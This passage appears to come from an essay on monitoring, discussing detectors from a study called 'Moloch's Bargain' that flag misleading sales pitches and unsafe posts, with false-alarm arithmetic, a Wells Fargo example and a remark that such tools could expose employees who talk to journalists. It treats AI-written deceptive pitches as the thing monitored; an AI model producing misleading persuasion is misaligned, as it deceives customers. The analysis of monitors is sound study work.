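The detectors in *Moloch's Bargain* give a rough idea of how well this might work. El and Zou compared them with human judgments on a few examples. The sales detector caught eight of ten misleading pitches and wrongly flagged none of ten honest ones. The detector for posts that encouraged unsafe behaviour caught only six of ten. Ten honest pitches are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of, say, 5 percent. At that rate, if 20 of 1,000 pitches were misleading, the sales detector would flag 16 of them along with 49 honest ones. An inspector would have to read only 65 pitches instead of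 1,000, but she could not safely punish anyone based on a flag alone.

Monitoring also helps only if the results reach someone who will act on them. The leaders of Wells Fargo's branch business already knew about the false accounts, so giving them a better detector might have changed little. Sending its results directly to the board or a regulator would have been more useful. Managers could use the same technology to find out which employees were talking to journalists.
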